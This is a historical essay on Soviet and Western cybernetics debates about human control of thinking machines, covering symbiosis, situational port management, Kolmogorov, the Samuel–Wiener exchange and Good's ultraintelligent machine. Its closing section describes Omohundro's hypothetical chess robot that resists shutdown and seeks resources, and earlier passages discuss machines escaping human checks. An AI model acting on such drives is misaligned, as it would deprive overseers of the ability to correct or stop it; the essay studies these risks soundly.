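Kolman's account of war left out the Soviet army, which had more computing power than any other organisation in the country. Soviet planners put weapons well ahead of the planned society that was supposed to make weapons unnecessary. In the mid-1960s, economists asked the Ministry of Defence, which was building its own network, to let civilians use it too. Baltic Worlds quotes the reply: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The ministry got all the money it asked for to spend on technology. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to design the economic network, got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school because it had no building. Its first network consisted of that machine and another in Leningrad. In 1968 there were nine computers in all of Lithuania.

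Kolman could have answered that capitalist states had forced the arms race on the Soviet Union, a serious argument since the Americans had built the bomb first and used it. American officials were about as confident that the threat came from the Soviet side. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led a CIA group on Soviet cybernetics, warned Attorney General Robert Kennedy and others that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics seriously threatened the West. Five days later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the presidential adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote that if America went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". President Kennedy asked his science adviser for a panel of experts to investigate. One of its members, the AI researcher Herbert Simon, later called the CIA's report a fairy story. The analysts had mistaken Soviet authors' enthusiasm for government policy and reported a network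 of computer centres that did not exist.

Both governments thus feared what the other's computers would do and spent money in response. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency funded work on artificial intelligence generously, although it is not clear how much this fear influenced the funding. Neither government needed a private owner's greed as a motive, because each could justify its spending by the other's weapons. Even if one side was to blame for starting the race, that would not make the other side's machines safe.

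Conflicts between socialist states are stronger evidence against the claim that common ownership ends war. In August 1968, the year the collection appeared, the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, where Kolman was a member of the Academy of Sciences. In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other in fighting on the Ussuri River. Both countries had abolished large-scale private ownership, and both had nuclear weapons.

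Socialist ownership did not prevent the technical failures that Wiener had in mind either. On the night of 26 September 1983, the computers of the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket engines. The state owned every machine in the chain, as well as the missiles that would have been launched in response. Petrov's instructions were to pass the warning on, and an officer who had fully adopted the will of his service as his own would presumably have done so.

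## The reply that people and machines will work as one system

Petrov's computers reported missiles, and he decided whether to believe the report. Many Soviet authors expected computers to work like this, as parts of a system that also includes people. This expectation gave them another answer to readers who feared a revolt of the machines. If a computer only works jointly with people, it never becomes a separate power that could oppose them. A lasting division of work between people and computers is called man-machine symbiosis.

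Authors pictured the joint system in three ways. Some thought the computer amplifies the human intellect as a crane amplifies muscle. Others planned a dialogue in which people set the tasks and judge the results, while the computer does the work in between. A few expected people and devices to merge physically.

### Amplifying the intellect

The most widely shared picture was of the computer as an amplifier of human thought. Kirtchik finds that supporters and critics of cybernetics came to agree that a computer is a tool to think with. Andrei Ershov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, promoted the algorithm as an amplifier of human creativity, and Dorodnitsyn had used the same picture.

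An ideal amplifier with gain *A* turns an input *x* into an output *y = Ax*. Comparing machines to amplifiers is reassuring because zero input gives zero output, so the machine adds only strength and the person supplies all the direction. But an error *e* in the input also becomes *Ae* in the output. If a manufacturer slightly misstates what he wants, the mistake does little harm when he is working with a pencil, but a great deal when an automatic factory carries it out.

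The comparison with muscle also fails when somebody has to check the result. A crane driver can't lift a ten-tonne load himself, but he can see where it is. The work of an amplified intellect can sometimes be checked too. Finding by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a while, but confirming it takes one multiplication. A schedule is harder to check. Ten ships can use a single berth in 3,628,800 different orders, and a harbour master can confirm that the computer's order is workable but has to trust that it is the best.

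Mikhail Botvinnik, a world chess champion and an electrical engineer, tried to build an amplifier whose reasoning a person could follow. According to Kirtchik, he analysed a chess master's play as a control system with three levels and tried to turn the analysis into a program called Pioneer. He worked on it until a few years before his death in 1995 but never produced a competitive player. Meanwhile, a Moscow group built Kaissa, which became world champion among chess programs by searching through combinations of moves. Members of the academic programme on artificial intelligence classed Kaissa as operations research rather than artificial intelligence because it did not imitate human thought. Their preference for human-like reasoning was reasonable, since a person can more easily correct a partner whose reasons resemble his own.

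Botvinnik also proposed using Pioneer outside chess, in 1979 for planning repairs to power station equipment and later for planning the national economy over fifteen and twenty-five years. A grandmaster can see within seconds that a proposed move loses a rook, but nobody can judge a twenty-five-year plan that quickly. The amplifier would therefore have been strongest on the problems where its user was least able to notice a mistake.

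### Licklider's partnership and Glushkov's dialogue

The American psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, thought the comparison to an amplifier suited an older kind of machine. In earlier man-machine systems the operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the mechanical parts only extended his arm or eye. Licklider wanted a partnership closer to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He also saw that automation could have a worse result. Engineers had tried to make some large systems fully automatic and fallen short, so the remaining operators did whatever had not been automated and were there "more to help than to be helped".

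In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he counted as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours converting six experiments on the intelligibility of speech to a common measure, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He granted that one man observing himself was an inadequate sample. From it he derived a division of work in which computers would calculate, plot, search and test models, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. People would also handle very improbable situations, which he thought were together too numerous to neglect.

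The Soviet counterpart was the ASU (*avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*), or automated system of management. The name implies a division of work between people and machines, because Soviet engineers used a different adjective, *avtomaticheskaya* ("automatic"), for systems that run without people. Glushkov wrote a textbook, *Введение в АСУ* (Introduction to ASU), and a Kiev publisher issued its second edition in 1974 in a series for engineers. The publisher's note listed the psychology of work among the subjects that every engineer should now know.

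For planning, Glushkov favoured what he called a dialogue method. A standard optimisation program searches for the best solution within fixed limits. Glushkov pointed out that a planner can often change the limits, and that the computer should help him decide which. Suppose that in the earlier example of steel and coal, where the plan required 100 tonnes of each, the mines can produce only 95 tonnes of coal. A program with fixed limits reports that the plan is impossible and stops. In a dialogue, the planner asks what would make it possible, and the computer calculates that the plan works if the steelworks burns about 0.45 tonnes of coal for each tonne of steel instead of 0.5, or if the other users of coal accept 45.25 tonnes instead of 50. The planner can then ask the steelworks whether it can save that much, or find out which of the other users would be left without enough heating.

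Here a person sets the task and judges the answers, as the reply promises. But another solution would keep the 50 tonnes of coal and leave 80.5 tonnes of steel instead of 90. If the programmer has fixed the steel target, perhaps because the steel is for tanks, the planner never sees this option. He chooses freely, but only among the answers the programmer has allowed.

Around 1970 Glushkov had proposed a similar partnership for proving theorems. A mathematician writes out a proof, and the computer accepts every step that is "evident", meaning that it can fill in the missing reasoning. For example, a weak program accepts the claim that the square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8 only if the mathematician also writes that *(2k + 1)² = 4k(k + 1) + 1* and that *k(k + 1)* is even. A stronger program accepts the claim at once. Each improvement lets the mathematician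 write less. He still picks the theorem, but the method does not fix how much of the proof he will eventually write.

### Dispatching ships by situational management

From the mid-1960s onwards, the mathematician Dmitry Pospelov, who shared a surname with the general Germogen Pospelov, worked out the most detailed Soviet scheme for joint control. He called it situational management and meant it for objects such as seaports, cities and ecosystems. According to Kirtchik, he thought ordinary control theory could not handle these objects because they are often unique, nobody can formally state their purpose and so optimise it, and some of their parts have free will. A port, unlike a steam engine, has captains, dockers and customers who all want different things.

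Pospelov drew on the work of the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, who had studied how railway dispatchers think. In a 1972 book they criticised the General Problem Solver, an American program, for treating a problem as a maze in which the solver picks the best of several given turnings at every step, whereas dispatchers seldom receive a list of options. Pushkin and Pospelov proposed a machine that would store a model of its surroundings and build the maze for itself. They called it the giromat, a name from a novel by Lem.

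In situational management, experienced dispatchers first describe typical situations in a restricted language close to ordinary speech and give the decision they would take in each. Pospelov devised what he called pseudo-physical logics so that the program could handle phrases such as "quite far" and "neither far nor close". These logics imitate a person's rough everyday sense of distance, time and cause.

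The program then sorts the situations into classes according to the decisions. This works because there are far more situations than decisions. With ten ships and five berths there are 30,240 ways of filling the berths, but a dispatcher may have only a dozen things he can do, such as mooring a ship, keeping it waiting or moving another out. In Pospelov's notation a rule has roughly the form

*S: Q → (U) → Q′*,

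which means that if the port is in situation *Q* and its operating rules *S* permit action *U*, the program applies *U* and expects situation *Q′*.

When the program receives a report on the current situation, it first determines whether any action is needed. If so, it assigns the situation to a class and looks up the rules for that class. If several rules fit, it predicts the result of each and compares them. If none fits, it either randomly picks an action that would affect the port only slightly or does nothing.

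Suppose that a ship carrying fruit arrives at a port with two berths, where one ship is unloading coal and another timber. The experts have put "perishable cargo waits, no berth will be free soon, another cargo can wait" into a class whose decision is to move one of the ships out. There are two ships to choose from, so the program must compare them. A. Ya. Fridman (2022), writing in the journal *Avtomatika i telemekhanika* (Automation and Remote Control), gives a measure for comparisons of this kind in a system based on Pospelov's theory. It divides each deviation from a desired value by the deviation that is still tolerable, then takes the root mean square of the results. Zero means that everything is as desired, 1 that every quantity is at the edge of its tolerance, and anything well above 1 that the state is unacceptable. If the fruit ship may wait *w* hours with a tolerance of 12, and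 the ship that makes way may lose *d* hours with a tolerance of 24, the score is

*J = √(½[(w/12)² + (d/24)²])*.

| Action | Hours the fruit ship waits | Hours the other ship loses | Score *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both ships alone | 18 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Move the coal ship out | 3 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Move the timber ship out | 6 | 18 | 0.64 |

The program proposes moving the coal ship. But the dispatcher knows that the coal is for the town's power station, which has enough left for ten hours, so he moves the timber ship instead. The experts had described cargoes that spoil but had not considered that a customer might run out of supplies. The dispatcher corrects this omission because he knows the town, and better arithmetic would not have fixed it.

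This correction requires a person to decide on the program's proposal, and not every version of the method includes that step. In Pospelov's basic scheme the program issues the chosen action for execution, so human judgement enters mainly beforehand, through the experts. Fridman's program presents the preferred arrangement to a person who decides. It also passes any circular dependencies it finds in the model to the user, who understands what they mean and allows or forbids them. Even in Fridman's version, a superior sets the desired values and the tolerances, so the dispatcher can refuse the coal proposal but can't change the score that ranked it first.

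The rule that a program should do little in unfamiliar situations is a weaker point. It is sensible when a ship of unusual length arrives, but if a tanker catches fire beside the grain store and no expert has described such a case, a program that prefers slight actions does the wrong thing. Licklider gave improbable cases to people for this reason. Gury Marchuk, president of the Academy of Sciences, hoped in 1987 that artificial intelligence would make automatic decisions flexible and consistent with common sense, but a program's common sense about fires has to come from someone who has considered them.

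Ports remained a natural use for situational control. *Bulk Freight at the Port* (Prohorenkov and Istratov, 2014) applies it to cargo transfer, with Murmansk as the example. Russian researchers still work on the method's rules. *Construction of logical-transformational rules for situational control of complex objects* (Melekhin and Khachumov, 2025) proposes a way to build them for objects whose operating conditions are not known in advance.

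Pospelov was also drawn to decentralised control, which is hard to reconcile with a dispatcher who confirms decisions. At winter schools held near Leningrad in the 1960s, he and others discussed the work of the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin, who studied simple automata that learn from rewards and penalties. They concluded that no centre could fully describe a large system, and that its parts would often coordinate better through local interaction. In 1984 Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky published a popular book on this idea, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*. Kirtchik notes that the idea fitted poorly with the centralised Soviet state. In a port run this way, each crane might move to another ship whenever it had stood idle too long, and the cranes would spread out along the quay. The dispatcher would have no proposal to accept or refuse. People would still design the rewards, but they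 would have to foresee how hundreds of cranes would respond to them.

### The cat, the rocket and the artificial heart

The collection by Berg and colleagues contains two essays on physically joining people to machines. "In the Symbiosis with the Robot" is by Fialkowski, who was Polish, so it shows what Soviet editors were willing to print rather than what a Soviet cyberneticist thought. "The Cyborg" is by Igor Akchurin, a Soviet philosopher.

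Fialkowski argues that evolution fitted the brain to the surroundings of our ancestors, who had to throw stones at animals, and that nothing guarantees it can solve every problem that space and the atom will present. Drivers in rush-hour traffic and jet pilots already work near the limit of the brain's speed. When events move too fast for the pilot, the autopilot takes over, and Fialkowski expects it to keep that role. He thinks a device comparable to the whole brain is possible but hundreds of years away, though he says he may be a pessimist.

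Fialkowski doubts that machines able to set their own problems would be easy to control, and he looks for a way out in what he calls bioelectrical systems. His example is a cat whose isolated head watches a screen showing a rocket's target. The nerves that would have moved the cat's muscles now drive the motors that steer the rocket. He gives no source for this, but there was a fairly similar project during the Second World War, when the American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a glide bomb by pecking at an image of its target. The armed forces never used them. Fialkowski suggests that people could form more complex unions of this kind with information-processing devices and think at speeds nobody can now imagine. Conflict with automata would disappear, because it would no longer make sense to ask whether a given thinker was an automaton or a human being. He accepts that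 the resulting humanity would have little in common with us.

The cat is an awkward example for him because, although it has been joined to a machine as closely as anything could be, it controls nothing that matters. Somebody else chose the target, built the rocket so that the cat's impulses would carry it there, and removed the cat's body. We can ask whose purpose the rocket serves without deciding whether an animal or an automaton is steering it. Likewise, a person connected to a fast processor might control it or only carry out its aims, depending on which of them sets the target, and joining the two does not settle that. Even if the new humanity lived in harmony with its own devices, that would not help the people who had not joined it.

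Akchurin discusses a milder change, the replacement of organs. He reports that engineers and doctors have already built artificial hearts, lungs and kidneys, and he asks how far science may go. He writes that almost everyone, on first hearing of the idea, feels something like shock and thinks that no one has the right to carry out such experiments, even on himself. He answers that the medieval scholastics forbade dissection in nearly the same words, and that Calvin sent Michael Servetus to the stake although Servetus had described the circulation of the blood through the lungs. He adds that people already interfere with the brain when they take a tablet for a headache, and that forbidding artificial organs would condemn many patients to death.

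This is a good argument for artificial kidneys but a weaker one for every kind of union between people and machines, because a processor connected to a person's brain might affect what he wants, and an artificial kidney doesn't. Akchurin says that people should study seriously where the limit of permissible interference lies. At the start of the essay he allows for an area into which nobody may intrude, "including all humanity as a whole", even with the kindest intentions.

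Even the artificial heart creates a kind of dependence that the image of symbiosis leaves out. Suppose that only the manufacturer's engineers can adjust the rate of its pump. The patient then lives in intimate association with a machine that has no will, but a company or a ministry can stop his heart. Akchurin's cyborg was meant for space travel, so it might be very far from the nearest engineer.

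### How long the partnership would last

Licklider did not expect people and computers to stay partners. He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems" and thought that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He conceded that they would one day dominate thinking, partly, he admitted, to avoid arguing with artificial intelligence enthusiasts. A study group working for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He wrote that people would set the goals, "of course, at least in the early years", but did not say who would set them later.

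Most of the Soviet authors wrote as if the partnership had no end, but they relied on other arguments for this. One was that thought belongs only to society, so a computer remains a tool however good it becomes. But a ministry could hand a device every decision about its ports and still call it a tool. Kirtchik concludes that in the Soviet programme an intelligent machine would eventually take control where people failed to cope with complexity. On that reading, the machine gets the hardest cases, whereas Licklider reserved some of them for people.

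Dmitry Pospelov gave a better reason for keeping people in the system. In a 1976 newspaper interview he said that human intelligence could not be reduced to logic or calculation, and that no existing program could yet imitate it. The second point was provisional, because his own research aimed to give machines the approximate, everyday knowledge that logic lacked, and the more it succeeded, the less they would need a dispatcher to supply it. His remark about purposes is more lasting. If nobody can write down once and for all what a port is for, somebody has to keep deciding, and the people who live and work there have a claim to do so that doesn't depend on their being cleverer than the computer. That claim covers the port's aims, but it doesn't show that a person should approve each ship.

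A dispatcher who improves a port's results may make them worse once its program improves. Suppose that the program makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are wrong. The dispatcher corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly spoils 2 per cent of the right ones. He prevents 50 errors and adds 18, so the port does better with him. If an improved program makes only 20 wrong proposals, the same dispatcher, with the same success rates, prevents 10 errors and adds about 20. Efficiency is then no longer a reason to keep him. There may still be a reason to keep him, because people should be able to stop the port when it does something they do not want. His employer would then have to accept some worse schedules and make sure that he can still recognise a bad proposal when nearly all of them are good.

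## The reply that machines may equal or surpass people without threatening them

The port's program now does one job better than its dispatcher, and the port needs him only so that somebody can still stop the program. Most Soviet authors expected people to stay ahead in what mattered most, because only people think or because only people set goals. Kolmogorov gave up that expectation. In "Automata and Life", the lecture that Berg and colleagues reprinted, he counted himself among the boldest cyberneticists, who see no limit in principle to what their science can explain about life and consciousness. He thought people could one day build living beings with feelings, will and thought, which would reproduce and go on evolving. He told his audience that their fear of such things was senseless.

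### What Kolmogorov granted

Turing had asked whether one could build a machine that nobody can tell from a person. Kolmogorov found that question shorter and simpler than his own, but thought it missed the point. He wanted to know whether people could create new life as highly organised as their own and perhaps quite unlike it. His idea does not limit the new life to the human level.

Kolmogorov also argued that an artificial mind could be smaller than people supposed. Sceptics said that the human cortex alone has 10¹⁰ nerve cells. He answered that conscious thought handles little information. By his account, a slalom racer takes in and processes more information in ten seconds on the course than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking. He inferred that a model of conscious life would need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain. The example doesn't prove this,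 because it compares amounts of information and ignores how difficult the mathematician's thinking is. But if Kolmogorov was right, thinking machines were closer than one would expect from the number of nerve cells.

Tondl thought that the number of elements was no obstacle in principle, but he took their unreliability more seriously. The more elements a machine has, the sooner one of them fails. If each lasted ten million hours on average (more than 1,100 years), a machine with 10¹⁰ of them would have a failure about every 3.6 seconds and would need many spares to keep working. Tondl did not think this set a permanent limit, and he pointed out that the best-educated brain fails at some tasks too.

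Kolmogorov did recognise one limit on both people and machines. Suppose three switches control a lamp and each can point left or right. They have 2³ = 8 joint positions. The wiring determines whether the lamp is lit in each position, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible wirings. With *n* switches there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The table shows how long a person writing down one wiring a second and a machine listing a million a second would take to list them all.

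| Switches | Possible wirings | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 4 minutes | under a millisecond |
| 4 | 65,536 | 18 hours | 0.07 seconds |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 136 years | 72 minutes |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 billion years | 585,000 years |

Being a million times faster lets the machine handle only one or two more switches. Kolmogorov called a number "small" if one can list every arrangement of that many elements. In his rough scheme, 3 was small for a person and 10 for a machine. Ten is generous in the lamp example, because the number of ways to wire ten switches has 309 digits. But he was right that machines will never solve a problem that can only be solved by an enormous search, however far technology advances.

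This limit does little to answer the fear that machines will outdo people, because a machine only has to search better than the people it competes with. Samuel's checkers program beat him without listing every possible game, and Kolmogorov himself advised cyberneticists to look for problems that do not need a large search.

Kolmogorov had a low opinion of the machines of his day, including programs said to compose music. Such a program stores perhaps seventy cowboy songs, takes four notes from one of them, finds every song that contains those notes in the same order, picks one at random and copies its next note. It then repeats the process with the latest four notes. Matching seven notes instead of four would almost always leave the program stuck with a single song, which it would play to the end, while matching only two would produce noise. Kolmogorov thought that until people understood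 how beings that need music differ from beings that do not, such programs could imitate composition only superficially.

### The fear he called senseless

The lecture ends with what Kolmogorov called the ethical side of cybernetics. He thought people were hostile to the subject because they were unwilling to admit that a human being is a material system, complex but finite, and can therefore be simulated. Some found this idea degrading. Others were repelled by the thought that science might learn all their secrets, so that somebody could "encode" a person and send him elsewhere by telegraph. Some also worried that analysis might find no rational ground for calling one kind of music nobler than another.

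He answered that such feelings come only from half-knowledge. Anyone who really understood how people work would admire them more, because their finite structure contains unlimited possibilities and they can draw on the whole of human culture. He asked his listeners to replace the "silly and senseless fear of our simulation by automatons" with satisfaction that people can create such complicated and wonderful things, when not long ago they thought simple arithmetic incomprehensible and lofty.

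This is a good answer to the fear of losing one's dignity. The example of arithmetic is well chosen, since people did not become contemptible when calculating machines took over long division, a skill once admired. In *Письмо А. И. Бергу* Kolmogorov made the same point about art and science, arguing that success in modelling creative work cannot diminish the value and beauty of what people have created. A mathematician's proof of a theorem is still an achievement if a machine later finds a shorter one.

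His consolation works best for the people who build the machines. A translator whom a computer has replaced may take little satisfaction in the fact that "man" built it if its builders work at an institute in another city. The consolation is weakest in the case Kolmogorov thought most interesting, in which artificial beings reproduce and improve themselves. People would have created the early generations, but they could claim only indirect credit for what the later ones achieved.

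This reply does not address the loss of control. A man can accept that he is a finite material system and still object when the furnace door stays locked and the furnace does not stop when he presses the button. He objects to what the furnace is doing to him, and understanding his own brain better would not change that.

### Lem's machine and the anthill

Kolmogorov came close to the subject of control when he mentioned Lem's story "The Friend", but he described its plot in a single clause. He was discussing whether artificial life might be unlike ours, and he went straight on to the novelist Ivan Yefremov, who held that all perfect things resemble one another, so highly organised beings anywhere would have two eyes and a nose. Kolmogorov asked why such a being should not look like a mould spread over rocks. He did not discuss what an alien mind might want from us.

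Later Kolmogorov imagined an observer who has no sympathy for people, cannot understand what they think or feel, and studies them as we study an anthill. After a while the observer would grasp what railway timetables are for, because he would see that a person who loses his timetable misses his train. A theatre would puzzle him, because crowds arrive in the evening, a few people climb onto a platform and make disorderly movements, the rest sit quietly, and then everyone leaves without discussing it. Kolmogorov wanted a language in which such an observer could describe human life objectively, and which people could also use to describe any highly organised system they met.

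He did not consider what the observer might do next. A road engineer may know a lot about ants and still build his road through their nest, because he has no reason to go round it. An intelligent machine without sympathy for people would be in the observer's position. If it had work to do where people live, it could be dangerous without hating anybody or wanting to rule.

The lecture does contain an idea that would help people keep such a machine under control. Kolmogorov says that one can find out what goes on in another mind by studying behaviour in detail, by studying the structure of the brain, or by sympathetic understanding. Sympathy works well with a cat or a dog, whose wishes are clear to an attentive person who knows nothing about reflexes. It works less well with birds and fish. With a machine unlike any animal it might not work at all, and people would need the two objective methods.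 Dorodnitsyn's proposal badly needed such methods. Someone who could read Kashtanka's attachments from the structure of her brain would have known before the performance whom she would follow. Even then, as Wiener objected, an inspection that takes a year protects nobody from a machine that acts within a minute.

### Whether to build them

Kolmogorov qualifies the lecture's optimism in one sentence, which the Army translation obscures. He says that creating highly organised living beings is beyond the technology of the day. In the English version, he then adds that the "practical feasibility" of the work will remain controversial if the technical difficulties are overcome. This makes little sense, because overcoming them would make the work feasible. The Russian text has *целесообразность*, the noun related to the adjective he uses for purposeful systems, which in a sentence like this means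 whether something is worth doing. He was saying that even if people could build such beings, it would be at least debatable whether they should.

He gave no reasons for his doubt, which could be about cost, usefulness, morality or danger, so it would be wrong to treat it as a warning. It does show that he separated whether people could make artificial life from whether they would choose to, two questions that the closing words of the lecture tend to blur. People might take great satisfaction in being able to make artificial life and still decide not to make it.

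The commentary on *Письмо А. И. Бергу* prints an outline that Kolmogorov left among his papers for a book or long article on cybernetics. Its last section lists ways in which organised systems improve, including selection, learning by trial, self-programming and the attachment of subordinate systems. The list ends with the creation of programmed systems of a higher level, followed by "Social contract", in quotation marks, and "Artificial living beings". Kolmogorov did not explain the entry, but he was more likely giving two examples of systems that people could design, a state and an artificial organism, than planning to set terms between people and their creations.

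### Possessions, successors and risks

Authors who expect machines to surpass people have very different reasons for not being alarmed. One is that the machines still belong to people, so their abilities count as human abilities. Tondl stated this most clearly, though he was a Czech reporting on the Soviet debate. He argued that nobody can assess what people can do apart from their tools, technology and scientific knowledge, so every advance in what cybernetic devices can do is also an advance in what people can do.

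Tondl's way of counting a machine's abilities as ours is reasonable for a tool that does what its user wants, just as a rider's speed includes his horse's. If the horse bolts, the rider travels as fast as ever, but the speed is no longer an ability of his. Counting the machine's abilities as ours therefore presupposes that we control the machine, so it cannot be a reason to expect that we will.

Sobolev's 1958 article with Lyapunov presented computers as aids to the intellect, which suggests a view close to Tondl's. But the article appeared three years before Kolmogorov's lecture and did not discuss rivalry between people and machines, so it is too little evidence to tell how Sobolev regarded machines that were better than people at everything.

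One could also welcome superior machines even if they take our place. Berg and his co-editors write in their foreword that some scholars had begun to discuss machines displacing people, but they do not name these scholars there and did not share their enthusiasm. Kolmogorov is the obvious candidate, but his lecture does not support counting him among them. He recommends a satisfaction felt by people, which requires that there still be people, and he never says that they should make way for anything. Fialkowski did accept successors unlike us, but he expected them to be people joined to machines rather than machines that had replaced people.

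Dorodnitsyn, with his built-in attachment to people, represents a third attitude, that superior machines are dangerous but manageable. Kolmogorov proposed no such precaution.

Glushkov's and Amosov's views are harder to determine. OGAS was meant to balance plans faster than officials could, which is far from having better judgement than they did, and its design does not show what Glushkov expected of a machine with such judgement. Amosov proposed a research programme for modelling living things and society, which does not settle whether a complete model of a mind would be safe. Reading confidence or alarm into these plans would be guesswork.

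Artobolevsky, Kobrinsky and Kolman, who attacked Kolmogorov's lecture, doubted that machines could think, so they did not accuse him of recklessness. Kolmogorov had his own reasons for leaving danger out. He was already defending the right to discuss artificial life at all, and he promised Berg that the magazine would heed Keldysh, the Academy's president, if Keldysh found the popular account of the lecture inadmissible. In his letter to Berg he also wrote that the real achievements of cybernetics were more modest than popular books claimed. He later told Lyapunov, Berg's deputy on the council, that he doubted it had been wise to include this. If he worried about admitting officially that the machines were still crude, he was unlikely to volunteer that better ones might be dangerous.

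Kolman unintentionally made an argument that a Soviet pessimist could have used. He wrote that beings who lived in water might have no geometry, nor even arithmetic in our sense, so people could not make contact with them through either science. He thought that attributing thoughts and feelings like ours to such beings was no better founded than saying that opposite electric charges love each other. Kolman used this to argue against the idea that automata could model unfamiliar minds. But if Kolmogorov was right that people could build a mind quite unlike their own, and Kolman was right that they could not understand one, its makers could not tell what it would do.

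## First point of dispute: can a machine come to pursue goals its makers did not intend?

Kolman, a Marxist philosopher, held that every goal a machine pursues ultimately comes from people, so he did not intend his remark about incomprehensible minds as a warning. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program had given Wiener his main example, held the same view. Each position had supporters on both sides of the Cold War, since Wiener in Massachusetts and Kolmogorov in Moscow both doubted that a machine's makers determine all its goals.

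### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Wiener's article appeared in *Science* in May 1960, and Samuel answered it in the same journal on 16 September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his answer. A machine, he wrote, "does not possess a will", and apart from rare malfunctions nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Wiener had attacked this reassurance in his opening paragraphs. Samuel added that the intentions a machine seems to have are those its programmer specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. To think otherwise, he argued, was to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

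With this addition, Samuel concedes a good deal. A programmer who tells a machine to win at checkers also implicitly asks for whatever helps it win, such as an extra king. Samuel counts the goal of getting a king as indirectly the programmer's own intention. By the same rule, he would have to count the goal of keeping the power on, if the machine could reach its own plug and its rules led it to that goal.

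Samuel's last point, about magic and the will, did not divide people by country either. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in the American business magazine *Fortune*, that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought a man no more and no less determinate than a computer, since his genes program him at birth. They accepted the conclusion that Samuel presented as absurd, and so did Kolmogorov when he called people finite material systems.

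Burck also gives Samuel's reasons. By 1964 the checkers program beat Samuel consistently. He said that it used no technique unknown to people, and won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This supports his claim that there was nothing mysterious in the machine, but it also supports Wiener, because a maker who needs years to check an analysis cannot overrule the machine before its next move.

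Like Berg and his co-editors in Moscow, Samuel expected machines to rewrite their own rules, program one another and design more powerful successors. But he insisted that people would first have to show them how. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine will display, so people would remain superior to machines.

Burck's own article contains a counter-example. In 1960 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was running the Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The machine's connections grew stronger when it answered correctly, and it improved at recognising letters and numbers as a result. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of M.I.T. had pointed out that a person who picks a pattern out of a mass of detail often cannot say how he does it. Rosenblatt only had to know which answers were right, not how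 to reach them. Recognising success takes much less understanding than explaining how to achieve it, so a builder who can only recognise success may get a machine whose workings he cannot describe.

Samuel allowed one apparent exception to his rule, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of its builders. He thought making a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that a copy would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents for each nerve cell and 1 cent for each connection. But Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which at those prices would cost about $10.5 billion, less than half of what the United States spent on reaching the moon. The quintillion follows only if every cell connects to every other. Samuel's better reason was that nobody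 knew how the brain's cells were connected. He added that people would control a mechanical brain better to the extent that they understood it better. This principle is sensible, but it is not reassuring if people can build such a machine without understanding it.

Wiener had once been as calm as Samuel. In a comment that shares its title with Wiener's paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes Wiener as saying in 1952 that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener reasoned that computers were far less organised and complex than the brain. Samuel observed that this reason no longer held, since chips were promised with a million circuit elements per square centimetre. He nevertheless judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", because computers had done so much good. This is a fair verdict on machines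 up to 1981, though nearly all of them ran instructions that somebody had written line by line.

### Machines that design machines

Like Samuel, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, assumed that machines would design machines. Good (1962) wrote in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates* that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for only a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow.

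Good generalized the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

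If Samuel's principle is true, it makes Good's conclusion harder to avoid. If better teachers make better machines, a machine that understands design better than its engineers will also be a better teacher of the next machine. Samuel therefore has to argue that nobody can ever build the first such machine. But parents and schoolteachers regularly produce people who understand more than they do, though they don't design their pupils from nothing.

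Good's argument is about how capable later machines would be, and it leaves open what they would aim at. A long line of designers might each pass on their instructions perfectly, but the people who wrote the original instructions would be in a poor position to check, since by assumption they could not follow the designs. That is presumably why Good wanted the machine itself to explain how to control it. But people could rely on that explanation only if the machine were honest, which is one of the things they would be trying to check.

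### Goals that serve almost any other goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how a machine's abilities could lead it to pursue new goals. He considered a robot whose only purpose is to play chess well. If it can reason about its own situation, it can work out that it will win no games while it is switched off, that more computing power would help it win, and that it will play less chess if somebody changes its purpose. Unless its designers take precautions, it will resist being turned off and try to acquire resources.

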